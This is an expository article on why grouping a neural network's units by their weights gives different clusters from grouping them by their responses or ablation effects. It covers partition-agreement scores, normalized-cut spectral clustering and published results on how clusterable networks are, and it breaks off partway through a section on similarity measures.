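# Why clustering a neural network's units by connections and by function gives different groups

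## Units, partitions and how agreement between partitions is scored

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many similar parts called units. Most networks arrange their units in layers. The input layer receives numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. These pass through one or more hidden layers, and the output layer produces an answer, such as a score for each digit from 0 to 9. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total to get its activation. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

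During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. Anyone who has the trained network can read its weights without running it, but has to run it on some set of inputs to get activations.

"Unit" here means the smallest part of a network that a researcher is sorting into groups. It may be a single neuron. In image networks it may also be a convolutional channel, a bank of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the picture. In language models it may be an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, or an expert block, a sub-network that handles only some of the inputs.

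Researchers sort a trained network's units into groups because there are far too many to study one at a time. If each group does a recognisable job, the network becomes much easier to describe. A partition is an assignment of every unit to exactly one group, and researchers have made partitions from quite different kinds of information.

A connectivity-based partition groups a network's units using only the learned weights. The weights can be represented as a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them. Each node is a unit, and each edge carries the size of the weight between two units. Some methods look for groups with strong edges inside and weak edges to the rest of the graph. Others compare the units' weights directly. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) describes each neuron by a list of its incoming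 weights, its bias and its outgoing weights, clusters the lists without any data, and replaces each cluster with one representative neuron to shrink the network.

A response-based partition groups units that react similarly to inputs, on the assumption that neurons with similar activation profiles do similar jobs. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) lists some weaknesses of methods that rely on this assumption: the activation statistics depend on the choice and size of the dataset, and they can fluctuate when the weights change slightly.

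An effect-based partition groups units that influence the output, or the network's performance, in similar ways. Researchers usually measure this influence by ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution, typically by setting it to zero, and seeing what the network then gets wrong. *NEAT* (2025), a study of which neurons in a language model encode a given concept, zeroed every neuron in the top-ranked cluster at once rather than zeroing the top neurons individually. Ablation supports a stronger conclusion than recording activity does, because two functions may activate different populations of neurons without relying on separable machinery, as *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out.

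Response-based and effect-based partitions both group units by function, and the question is whether they match the partition that the connections give. We might expect them to match, since a unit can only influence what its weights reach. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) identifies an implicit assumption in research on biological networks that modular structure is sufficient for modular function, and notes a recent challenge to it. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) think that structural and functional modules should correlate, but write that the relationship between them "is not clear".

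### A network with four hidden units

A very small network can show how groupings can differ. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary independently and are never negative, and one hidden layer of four ReLU units. Units 1 and 2 receive $x_1$, and units 3 and 4 receive $x_2$. Units 1 and 3 feed into the output $y_1$, and units 2 and 4 feed into $y_2$. Every weight is 1 and every bias is 0, so the ReLUs have no effect and each hidden unit copies its input. Both outputs equal $x_1 + x_2$.

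Suppose $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 5$. The intact network then gives 8 at both outputs.

| Unit | Reads | Writes to | Activation | $y_1$ after ablating the unit | $y_2$ after ablating the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | $y_1$ | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | $x_1$ | $y_2$ | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | $x_2$ | $y_2$ | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Units 1 and 2 have the same activation on every input, and so do units 3 and 4. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, the activations of units 1 and 3 are uncorrelated. Grouping by response therefore gives {1,2} and {3,4}.

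In the ablation columns, ablating unit 1 or unit 3 damages only $y_1$, and ablating unit 2 or unit 4 damages only $y_2$, so grouping by effect gives a different partition, {1,3} and {2,4}. Ablating units 1 and 3 together drops $y_1$ to zero and leaves $y_2$ at 8, while ablating units 1 and 2 together drops both outputs to 5.

Neither partition is a mistake, and no noise or shortage of data is to blame for the difference. The units have one set of jobs when sorted by what they carry and another when sorted by where they deliver it. (The weights do not break the tie: the best cuts of the weight graph run equally well along either grouping, and a rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged can tip the balance.)

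### Scoring the agreement

It is easy to see that the partitions differ when there are only four units, but comparing partitions of thousands of units, with groups that vary in size and number, requires a score. Researchers use several scores, which give different values for the same pair of partitions.

Most of them start from a contingency table, which counts the units that fall into each combination of groups.

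| | Effect group {1,3} | Effect group {2,4} |
|---|---|---|
| Response group {1,2} | 1 | 1 |
| Response group {3,4} | 1 | 1 |

The Rand index looks at pairs of units. Two partitions agree on a pair if both put the two units together or both put them apart, and the index is the share of all pairs on which they agree:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{N_{11} + N_{00}}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, $N_{11}$ is the number of pairs in the same group in both partitions, and $N_{00}$ is the number in different groups in both. Four units make six pairs. The response partition groups unit 1 with 2, and 3 with 4. The effect partition groups unit 1 with 3, and 2 with 4. No pair is together in both partitions, and two pairs (1 with 4, and 2 with 3) are apart in both, so the Rand index is 2/6, or 1/3.

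Whether a score of 1/3 is low depends on how often unrelated partitions agree, and they can agree on many pairs. If a layer of 64 units is split at random, twice, into four groups of 16, the two partitions agree on average on about 64 per cent of pairs, mostly because any such split puts most pairs in different groups. Someone who assumed that unrelated partitions score zero would mistake a raw score of 0.64 for decent agreement.

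The adjusted Rand index repairs this by subtracting the score expected by chance and rescaling, so that identical partitions still get 1:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}$$

The standard version computes the expectation $\mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]$ by keeping the number and sizes of the groups and shuffling the units among them. For the four-unit network the shuffling is easy to do by hand. Four units split into two pairs in only three ways. One of the three matches the response partition exactly and has a Rand index of 1; the other two have 1/3. The average is 5/9, and the adjusted score is

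$$\frac{1/3 - 5/9}{1 - 5/9} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

A negative value means less agreement than chance would give on average. But the −0.5 is weak evidence on its own, because a pairing chosen at random from the three possible ones has a two-in-three chance of getting exactly this score. In such a small network, the evidence that the groupings really differ comes from the known wiring, and the score only describes the difference.

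The baseline also depends on how random partitions are drawn. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, point out that the usual shuffling fixes the group sizes, whereas a popular algorithm such as k-means fixes only the number of groups. If a random partition of the four units can be any split into two groups, including three against one, the expected Rand index falls from 5/9 to 25/49 and the adjusted score moves from −0.5 to about −0.36. Gates and Ahn found that the choice of random model can change which pairs of partitions are most similar, and that hardly any study justifies its choice. The adjusted Rand index also depends mostly on the large groups, because a group of 40 units contains 780 pairs and a group of 5 contains only 10.

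Normalized mutual information starts from a different thought: how much does a person who knows a unit's group in one partition learn about its group in the other? With $n_{ij}$ for the entries of the contingency table, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the sizes of the groups in each partition, the mutual information is

$$I = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N} \log \frac{N\, n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

Dividing the mutual information by the average entropy of the two partitions gives a score between 0 and 1. Entropy measures how uncertain a unit's group label is to begin with. In the example, every term contains $\log(4 \cdot 1 / (2 \cdot 2)) = \log 1$, so the mutual information is 0. Knowing that a unit belongs to {1,2} doesn't help predict whether it belongs to {1,3} or {2,4}. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, call a table of this form an "independence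 table".

Normalized mutual information needs a chance baseline even though it is zero when two partitions are independent. Of the three ways to pair up four units, one has a normalized mutual information of 1 with the response partition and two have 0, so the chance average is 1/3, and the example's 0 is below it. Chance averages are also above zero in larger sets, especially when there are many groups relative to the number of units. Vinh and colleagues generated 10,000 random partitions for each number of groups and compared them with a fixed "true" one. The average normalized mutual information and Rand index both rose with the number of groups, while the adjusted Rand index stayed close to zero.

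A partition that puts every object in its own group is the extreme case. It contains no information about any real grouping, but Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) show in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that its raw mutual information with the true partition is the highest possible. For the four-unit network, the partition {1},{2},{3},{4} gets a normalized score of 2/3 against the response partition, while the effect partition, which does carry some information about the network, gets 0. Jerdee and colleagues correct the bias by counting the information in the contingency table itself, and they normalize by the entropy of the true partition alone. The resulting score is asymmetric, which they defend by pointing out that a town's name determines its country but not the reverse. Their correction fits best when one partition is known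 to be correct. Neither a wiring partition nor a functional partition has that status, so it is probably sensible to report the score in both directions.

The results in *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) show why baselines matter with real networks. The study clustered the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by how their activity rises and falls together, and compared the clusters with published labels for 26 heads that play seven known roles in one task. Normalized mutual information was 0.41. Purity, the share of labelled heads that sit in the cluster where most heads of their role sit, was 0.85. When the role labels were shuffled among the 26 heads, the scores still averaged about 0.17 and 0.66. Chance would rarely produce differences this large, so the clusters do reflect the roles, but the purity of 0.85 is a much more modest result than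 it would be if shuffled labels scored zero.

The last of the four scores, element-centric similarity, is the average of a score for each unit. Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *On comparing clusterings*, define it through a random walk between units that share groups, which lets it handle overlapping and nested groups. For plain partitions, a unit's score is the number of units common to its groups in the two partitions (including the unit itself), divided by the size of the larger group. In the example, unit 1 is in {1,2} in one partition and {1,3} in the other. These groups share only unit 1 and have two members each, so unit 1 scores 1/2. The other three units also score 1/2, so the overall score is 0.5.

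This approach shows where two partitions disagree. The list of unit scores distinguishes partitions that agree about most of a layer but group a few units very differently from partitions that disagree a little about every unit. Its drawback is that the scores aren't corrected for chance. Random pairings of four units average 2/3, so the example's 0.5 is again below chance. Unrelated partitions average about 0.29 for 64 units in four groups of 16, and about 0.06 for 1,024 units in 32 equal groups.

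The scores are easiest to compare side by side. Each row sets the response partition {1,2},{3,4} against something else.

| Compared with | Rand | Adjusted Rand | Normalized mutual information | Element-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect partition {1,3},{2,4} | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every unit alone | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Random pairings, on average | 0.56 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

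Only the adjusted Rand index has a chance level of zero. Gates and colleagues would not accept that as a reason to prefer it. They argue that two random partitions with the same number and sizes of groups do have something in common, so their score should stay above zero. That is reasonable if the group sizes themselves are of interest. But shared group sizes don't matter when the question is whether grouping by wiring and by function puts the same units together. For that question, it is better to use a corrected score, or an uncorrected one reported next to its chance level.

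Meilă (2005) proved in *Comparing Clusterings* that no sensible measure of agreement can simultaneously respect the ordering of partitions from coarse to fine, add up properly over parts of the data, and stay within fixed bounds. In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016) describe when to use the adjusted Rand index and when to use chance-corrected mutual information as an open problem. Many users report both scores.

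### Comparing memberships, links and quality

All of these scores compare which units are grouped together. Many studies on wiring and function compare something else, and readers can easily mistake their results for findings about partitions.

Lange and colleagues did compare memberships. They clustered each 64-unit hidden layer eight times, using four measures of how similarly units respond and four of how similar their effects are, and computed the element-centric similarity between every pair of partitions. Partitions of the same kind usually agreed well, but the response-based ones agreed little with the effect-based ones. The score has no built-in baseline, so their analysis of 500 untrained networks provides a useful comparison. All eight partitions are based on function, so the study does not directly test wiring against function. But if response and effect give different groups,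 a partition made from the weights cannot match both. In the four-unit network, for example, any partition that agrees perfectly with {1,2},{3,4} must disagree with {1,3},{2,4}.

A comparison of links works on pairs of units and never forms groups. For each pair of attention heads in different layers, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the weights allow the earlier head to influence the later one, and how strongly the activity of the two heads correlates. They then correlated these two measures across all the pairs. For GPT-2 Small the result was −0.03, in effect no relationship. This does not show that wiring clusters and activity clusters differ in this model, because Li and colleagues clustered only the activity graph and so had no wiring partition to compare with the activity partition. The correlation also leaves out pairs of heads in the same layer, which have no forward connection,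 yet the model has strong activity correlations within layers, and these help shape the clusters. Two sets of links can correlate weakly overall and still produce similar groups if the few strong links that hold the groups together coincide.

To compare the quality of partitions, researchers check whether each one passes some test. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) clusters neurons using either the weights or the correlations between activations, then tests the clusters for importance (how much the network's performance depends on them) and coherence (how consistently their neurons go with particular features of the input). Clustering by weights alone found important and coherent groups, which is good evidence that wiring carries information about function. It doesn't show whether the two methods found the same groups, since different partitions can pass the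 same test equally well. In the four-unit network, for example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same average, and a group's score is how much of the total output disappears, on average, when the group is ablated. Ablating any group in either the response partition or the effect partition removes half, so the two partitions tie, though no pair of units is together in both.

Such tests also call for caution for a more general reason. Clustering algorithms typically aim for high similarity within groups and low similarity between them, but Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering* warns that a good score on such a criterion does not necessarily make the clusters useful for the task at hand.

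Some studies compare how modular a network is by connections and by function, which is again a comparison of quality. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks (networks whose units feed back into one another) trained to keep the activity of two groups of units as independent as possible. The groups became functionally specialised, but in 10 of 20 runs the weights showed no clear modules, with a structural modularity score below 0.1. In the failed run that the paper examines in detail, one group had taken over both the input processing and the output, while the other had lost most of its connections and produced little besides noise. Noise is independent of almost anything, so this run met the training target without any real division of labour, and it is not a clear case of function without matching structure.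 A difference between two modularity scores can arise in this way, and it doesn't show which units would be grouped together by their connections.

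## Grouping units by their connections

To cluster a network by its weights, researchers first turn the weights into a graph. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this for image classifiers. The simplest case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Each input pixel, hidden neuron and output score is a node, and the size of each edge is the absolute value of the corresponding weight. The graph is undirected, leaves out the biases, and has no edges within a layer because neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other.

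In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels. One channel influences another through a small grid of weights called a kernel, often three by three, so a single edge often has to summarise nine numbers. Filan and colleagues add up the absolute values of these weights, known as the L1 norm. They also tried the square root of the sum of squares and got similar results. They leave the input layer and the final fully connected layers out of the graph.

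Many convolutional networks have a further operation between layers, batch normalization. It recentres each channel's values, divides them by a running estimate of their standard deviation $\sigma$, and multiplies them by a learned factor $\gamma$. This makes the raw weights misleading: a weight of 4 followed by a division by 8 does the same work as a weight of 0.5. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up by members of the same group, therefore multiplies the weights by

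$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The trained network stores $\sigma$, so there is still no need to run it on data. But $\sigma$ was computed from activations during training, which means that a trace of how the channels respond gets into a graph that is otherwise made of weights.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output directly to a later layer, bypassing those in between. The follow-up study treats a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons, so one unit can end up in more than one group.

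Taking absolute values discards the sign of each connection, so one that strongly suppresses a neuron counts the same as one that strongly excites it. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the signs when it clusters recurrent weights. It scores a partition by how much more positive weight than expected falls inside the groups, minus the same excess for negative weight. Putting two units that inhibit each other in the same group would count against the partition under this score, but not when absolute values are used.

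### The normalized cut

We could look for strongly connected groups by cutting as little edge weight as possible, but this often just separates one node from all the others. The normalized cut avoids this by measuring the edge weight cut from each group relative to the group's total edge weight.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the size of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. The degree of a node is the sum of its edges, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$, and the volume of a group $X$, written $\text{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Let $W(X, \bar{X})$ be the total size of the edges between $X$ and the rest of the graph. For a partition into $k$ groups,

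$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, puts a factor of 1/2 in front of the sum, so the same partition can have a score of 0.5 in one paper and 0.25 in another. The values below leave the half out, as Filan and colleagues do.

Without the half, the n-cut divided by $k$ is a probability. If we pick one of the $k$ groups at random, then pick an edge attached to its nodes with probability proportional to the edge's weight, it is the chance that the edge leads out of the group. With 12 groups, the n-cut is 0 if no edges connect different groups. It is about 11 if the nodes are assigned at random, since roughly eleven twelfths of each group's edge weight then leads outside.

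### The four-unit network as a ring

The weight graph of the network with four hidden units has eight nodes, counting the inputs and outputs, and eight edges of size 1. The edges form a ring that runs from $x_1$ to unit 1, $y_1$, unit 3, $x_2$, unit 4, $y_2$, unit 2 and back to $x_1$.

To split a ring of eight nodes in two, we have to cut at least two edges. The best cuts are through opposite edges, which leaves four nodes on each side. Each side then has a volume of 8, and the cut edges have a total weight of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. The ring has four pairs of opposite edges, so there are four best cuts. The table lists them and shows what happens to their scores when the weights are rescaled.

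| The two groups | Hidden units | All weights 1 | Incoming 2, outgoing ½ | Incoming ½, outgoing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, 1, 2, $y_1$ / $x_2$, 3, 4, $y_2$ | {1,2},{3,4} | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $x_1$, 1, 2, $y_2$ / $x_2$, 3, 4, $y_1$ | {1,2},{3,4} | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $x_1$, 1, 3, $y_1$ / $x_2$, 2, 4, $y_2$ | {1,3},{2,4} | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $x_2$, 1, 3, $y_1$ / $x_1$, 2, 4, $y_2$ | {1,3},{2,4} | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

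With all weights at 1, two of the best cuts give the response partition and two give the effect partition, so the weights give no reason to prefer either one.

The last two columns are more troubling, because all three networks compute the same function but have different weight graphs. A ReLU unit's output doubles when its input doubles, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Larger incoming weights increase the penalty for separating units that share an input, so the response partition scores much better than the effect partition. Larger outgoing weights make the effect partition score better by the same margin.

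When Filan and colleagues trained some networks to be clusterable, they worried that training would use this freedom to get better scores without making the network "more modular in any real sense". They therefore rescaled each hidden neuron after every step so that its incoming weights and bias had a norm of $\sqrt{2}$. This rule makes the graph well defined, but the answer is just as arbitrary. In the four-unit network, the rule makes the incoming weights $\sqrt{2}$ and the outgoing weights $1/\sqrt{2}$, and the response partition then beats the effect partition by 1/3 to 2/3. A norm of 1 would have kept the tie. They chose $\sqrt{2}$ to preserve the benefits of a standard way of initializing weights, which has nothing to do with which units belong together.

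### Spectral clustering, step by step

A network with a thousand neurons has too many partitions to check them all, and finding the one with the lowest normalized cut is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. The version that Filan and colleagues use has four steps.

1. Put the edge sizes in a matrix $A$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. Compute the normalized Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A)$.
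2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one number for every node.
3. Give each node $k$ coordinates, namely its numbers in the $k$ eigenvectors.
4. Run k-means on these points. This algorithm looks for $k$ centres such that each point is close to its nearest centre, and the points that share a centre form a group.

The eigenvectors help because of what they minimize. If each node $i$ gets a number $f_i$, then

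$$f^{\top}(D - A)f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. Finding the best two-way cut amounts to minimizing this expression when $f$ can take only two values, one for each group, with a condition that keeps the groups balanced. Spectral clustering drops the two-value requirement and lets $f_i$ be any number, which turns the search into a standard eigenvector problem. The k-means step then converts the numbers back into groups.

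When a graph consists of $k$ separate pieces, the method finds them exactly. The $k$ smallest eigenvalues are all zero, and all the nodes in a piece land on the same point, so k-means can easily separate the pieces. von Luxburg shows that the method also tolerates a few weak edges between the pieces. The error they cause is limited by the strength of the disturbance divided by the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th eigenvalues. In general, however, there is "no guarantee whatsoever" on how close the result comes to the best cut. In one family of ladder-shaped graphs, a close relative of the algorithm cuts a number of rungs that grows with the ladder's length, although cutting two edges would be enough.

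The ring shows another way the method can fail to give a unique answer. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the next one, about 0.29, occurs twice. Any mixture of the two eigenvectors for that repeated eigenvalue is equally valid, and different mixtures cut the ring in different places. If we ask for two groups, numerical details of the software determine whether units 1 and 2 end up together.

The researcher also has to choose $k$. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) sorts the eigenvalues and sets $k$ to the number below the largest gap. For example, a network with four clean modules should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. Filan and colleagues fixed $k$ at 12 for all their main experiments.

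### How clusterable are trained networks?

A first version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and small MLPs. The 2021 study replaced it and covered many more networks. A low n-cut can come from the sizes of the weights alone, because a network with a few large weights and many near zero is easier to cut than one whose weights are all alike, wherever the large weights are. Both studies had to account for this. In the 2021 study, Filan and colleagues did so by shuffling the weights within each layer at random, clustering the shuffled copy, and repeating this 50 times for each network. A trained network passed the test if its n-cut was lower than those of all 50 copies, which would happen about once in 51 times if the arrangement of the weights were random.

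The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Training ended with pruning, which removed 90 per cent of the weights. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, or with a penalty on large weights. The convolutional networks were a small design with three layers of 64 channels and a larger one called VGG, which learned to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The n-cuts here are averages over the five networks trained for each combination.

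| Network and data | Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | No pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
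| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

All 20 MLPs trained on the two datasets without a weight penalty passed, both before and after pruning. Pruning lowered the n-cut a lot in both the trained networks and their shuffled copies, so most of the drop comes from having fewer weights. Dropout widened the gap between the trained networks and their copies. This is surprising, because one might expect dropout to make neurons spread their weights over many others rather than rely on a few that could be dropped.

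The convolutional results are much less consistent. None of the 40 small convolutional networks passed after pruning. VGG networks passed reliably only with both dropout and pruning, and pruning is not standard practice. But six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

Passing the test doesn't mean that a network has clean modules. Dividing an n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group. For the MLPs with dropout and pruning, this share is about 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the shuffled copies. For ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks, it is 34.4 per cent, compared with 34.9 per cent for the shuffled copies. That difference is tiny, though statistically clear because the copies hardly vary. *Pruned Neural Networks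 Are Surprisingly Modular* calls its trained networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms, which is a fair description of most of the later networks too.

A low n-cut can mean that a network has broken pieces rather than useful parts. The shuffled copies of the L1 networks had an n-cut of only 2.72, far below the trained networks, probably because shuffling left small fragments that could be separated by cutting very little connection weight. Some MLPs trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected. Filan and colleagues sensibly retrained those networks until the problem went away.

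The number of groups matters less, as long as it isn't two. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all the pruned MLPs had lower n-cuts than all 320 shuffled copies, but with two groups none did. This may be because the two-way split with the lowest n-cut separates an MLP's early layers from its late ones. The n-cut of such a split depends only on the total weight in each layer, which shuffling within layers doesn't change.

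### Does the structure come from learning?

Filan and colleagues also trained MLPs on random images with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing, and none of the 20 passed the shuffle test. With 3,000, the networks without dropout memorized the labels, and all 10 passed. So the structure appears when a network learns something, even arbitrary labels, and not whenever training changes the weights. The trained networks also had lower n-cuts than copies whose surviving weights were shuffled among the same connections, so the structure doesn't come only from which weights survive pruning.

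Two further experiments tested whether the groups are related to separate jobs, with mixed results. In the first, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network can do this by processing the halves separately and combining the results late. The control task used two digits of the same class, so either half was enough. After pruning, the n-cut of the networks that had to add was 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for the control networks. On pictures of clothes, the two differences were much closer to each other, at 0.41 and 0.35.

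The second experiment mixed two kinds of image, handwritten digits and sets of vertical lines to be counted. If each kind of image had its own region of the network, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either kind alone. Instead, its n-cuts were between those for the two kinds alone. Separable steps within one task may therefore lead to separate wiring more than separate types of input do, but the evidence comes from a few small datasets, and the lines task was very artificial.

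These early results concern only image classifiers. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan's later doctoral thesis, cautions that not every group the clustering finds passes the tests of importance and coherence described earlier. The 2025 study of noise found that training itself produces modular wiring under a penalty modelled on neural noise that grows with a neuron's activity. Dropout noise also grows with activity, since zeroing a large activation changes more than zeroing a small one, and this may partly explain why dropout lowers n-cuts. Some recent work on language models groups neurons without using the weights between them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for example, links two neurons if they are often important for the same prompts.

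### How stable are the groups?

A low n-cut shows that some good partition exists, but comparing wiring with function requires knowing which units are in which group, and the evidence for that is weaker. The mathematical argument for spectral clustering is strongest when a graph is almost in separate pieces, and a network in which 70 per cent of the groups' edge weight goes outside the group is far from that. Filan and colleagues found that the clustering was less stable for the ImageNet networks, and ran k-means from 100 random starting points instead of the usual 10.

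*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured this kind of instability for another algorithm, Louvain, which looks for a partition with high modularity $Q$. Modularity is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance given each node's total edge weight. The study ran Louvain with ten random seeds on a graph of 133 attention heads in GPT-2. Modularity stayed between 0.264 and 0.285, but the adjusted Rand index between the first partition and each of the other nine averaged 0.84 and was as low as 0.67. Partitions with nearly equal modularity therefore put a fair number of heads in different groups. Someone who got an index of 0.67 between one of these partitions and a functional one might attribute the disagreement to a difference between wiring and function, even though rerunning Louvain can produce just as much disagreement.

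### Connected units and similarly connected units

So far, a group has meant a set of units with strong edges between them. But some methods also called "clustering by weights" group units with similar connections to the rest of the network, whether or not the units connect to each other.

Most algorithms for finding communities in graphs are based on the assumption that there are more edges within communities than between them, which makes sense for friendships. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) thought this assumption was wrong for layered networks, so they developed a different method for grouping units by their connections in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*. Two units in the same layer have no edge between them, so an algorithm that looks for strong edges can group them only through the units they both connect to in other layers.

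The method groups the units of one layer at a time. It first counts two units as connected only if the absolute value of the weight between them passes a threshold. It then assumes that each community has its own probability of connecting to each unit in the layer before and the layer after, and searches for the communities and probabilities that make the observed connections most likely. Two units tend to end up in the same community if they receive input from the same units and send output to the same units.

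As a test, they merged the data from three independent problems and trained one network on it, with 45 units in each layer. The method separated the three parts correctly. They then linked the problems by adding extra bundles of connections to the networks that generated the data, and the separation remained almost correct with up to seven bundles. For networks trained on data with independent parts, a clearer community structure generally went with lower error on new data, with a correlation of −0.58 over 300 networks in one setting. But the correlation was only −0.03 for networks trained on real statistics about Japanese municipalities, so clear communities are not a general sign of a well-trained network.

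A year later, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, changed the method to keep positive and negative connections separate. Other researchers run k-means directly on lists of weights, for instance to divide the neurons of a transformer layer into experts. The neuron-merging method described earlier uses similar lists. This suits its purpose because one neuron can replace another only if the two have similar connections, and a strong connection between them doesn't make them interchangeable.

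The two ideas can give different groups even in a tiny network. Suppose the inputs can now be negative and four ReLU units have the following weights.

| Unit | Weight from $x_1$ | Weight from $x_2$ | Feeds (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $y_1$ |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | $y_1$ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | $y_2$ |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | $y_2$ |

Unit 1 is active when $x_1$ is positive and unit 2 when it is negative, so $y_1$ is the absolute value of $x_1$. Likewise, $y_2$ is the absolute value of $x_2$. The weight graph has two disconnected pieces, so the grouping {1,2},{3,4} has a normalized cut of 0. K-means on the incoming weights groups the units differently, because units 1 and 2 are a distance of 2 apart, while unit 1 is only about 1.41 from unit 3 or unit 4. The best two groups are therefore {1,3},{2,4} or {1,4},{2,3}, and both split the pairs that compute the absolute values.

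Ignoring the signs would remove this conflict, but others would remain. For example, a separate piece of a network might have three units, each feeding its own output. The first reads only $x_1$, the second reads both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the third reads only $x_2$. A normalized cut can keep all three together without cutting any edges, since none lead out of the piece. But the first and third units share no connections, so similarity of connections gives no basis for grouping them.

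Watanabe and colleagues linked the two ideas when they computed a modularity score for their communities. They built a new graph in which the weight of the edge between two units is the number of units that both connect to, so units with similar connections are joined by strong edges. In the original four-unit network, unit 1 has one neighbour in common with unit 2 ($x_1$) and one with unit 3 ($y_1$), but none with unit 4. The new graph is a ring of four equal edges, and the response partition and the effect partition still tie. Comparing only incoming weights would break the tie in favour of {1,2},{3,4}, and comparing only outgoing weights would break it in favour of {1,3},{2,4}.

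Watanabe later grouped units by their activity rather than their weights. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) describes each hidden unit by how its activity correlates with every input and every output, then clusters these descriptions.

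## Grouping units by their responses and by their effects

Watanabe's later method combines what drives a unit and what the unit drives in a single description, while Lange and colleagues kept the two separate. They call two units similar "upstream" if the units respond alike to inputs, and similar "downstream" if the units have similar effects on the outputs. They measured each kind of similarity in two ways.

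### Four measures of similarity

All four measures give a number to every pair of units in the same hidden layer. Let $h_i(x_k)$ be the activation of unit $i$ on input $x_k$, and let $\bar{h}_i$ be its average over the $K$ inputs in the dataset. The covariance measure is

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(h_i(x_k)-\bar{h}_i\right)\left(h_j(x_k)-\bar{h}_j\right)\right|$$

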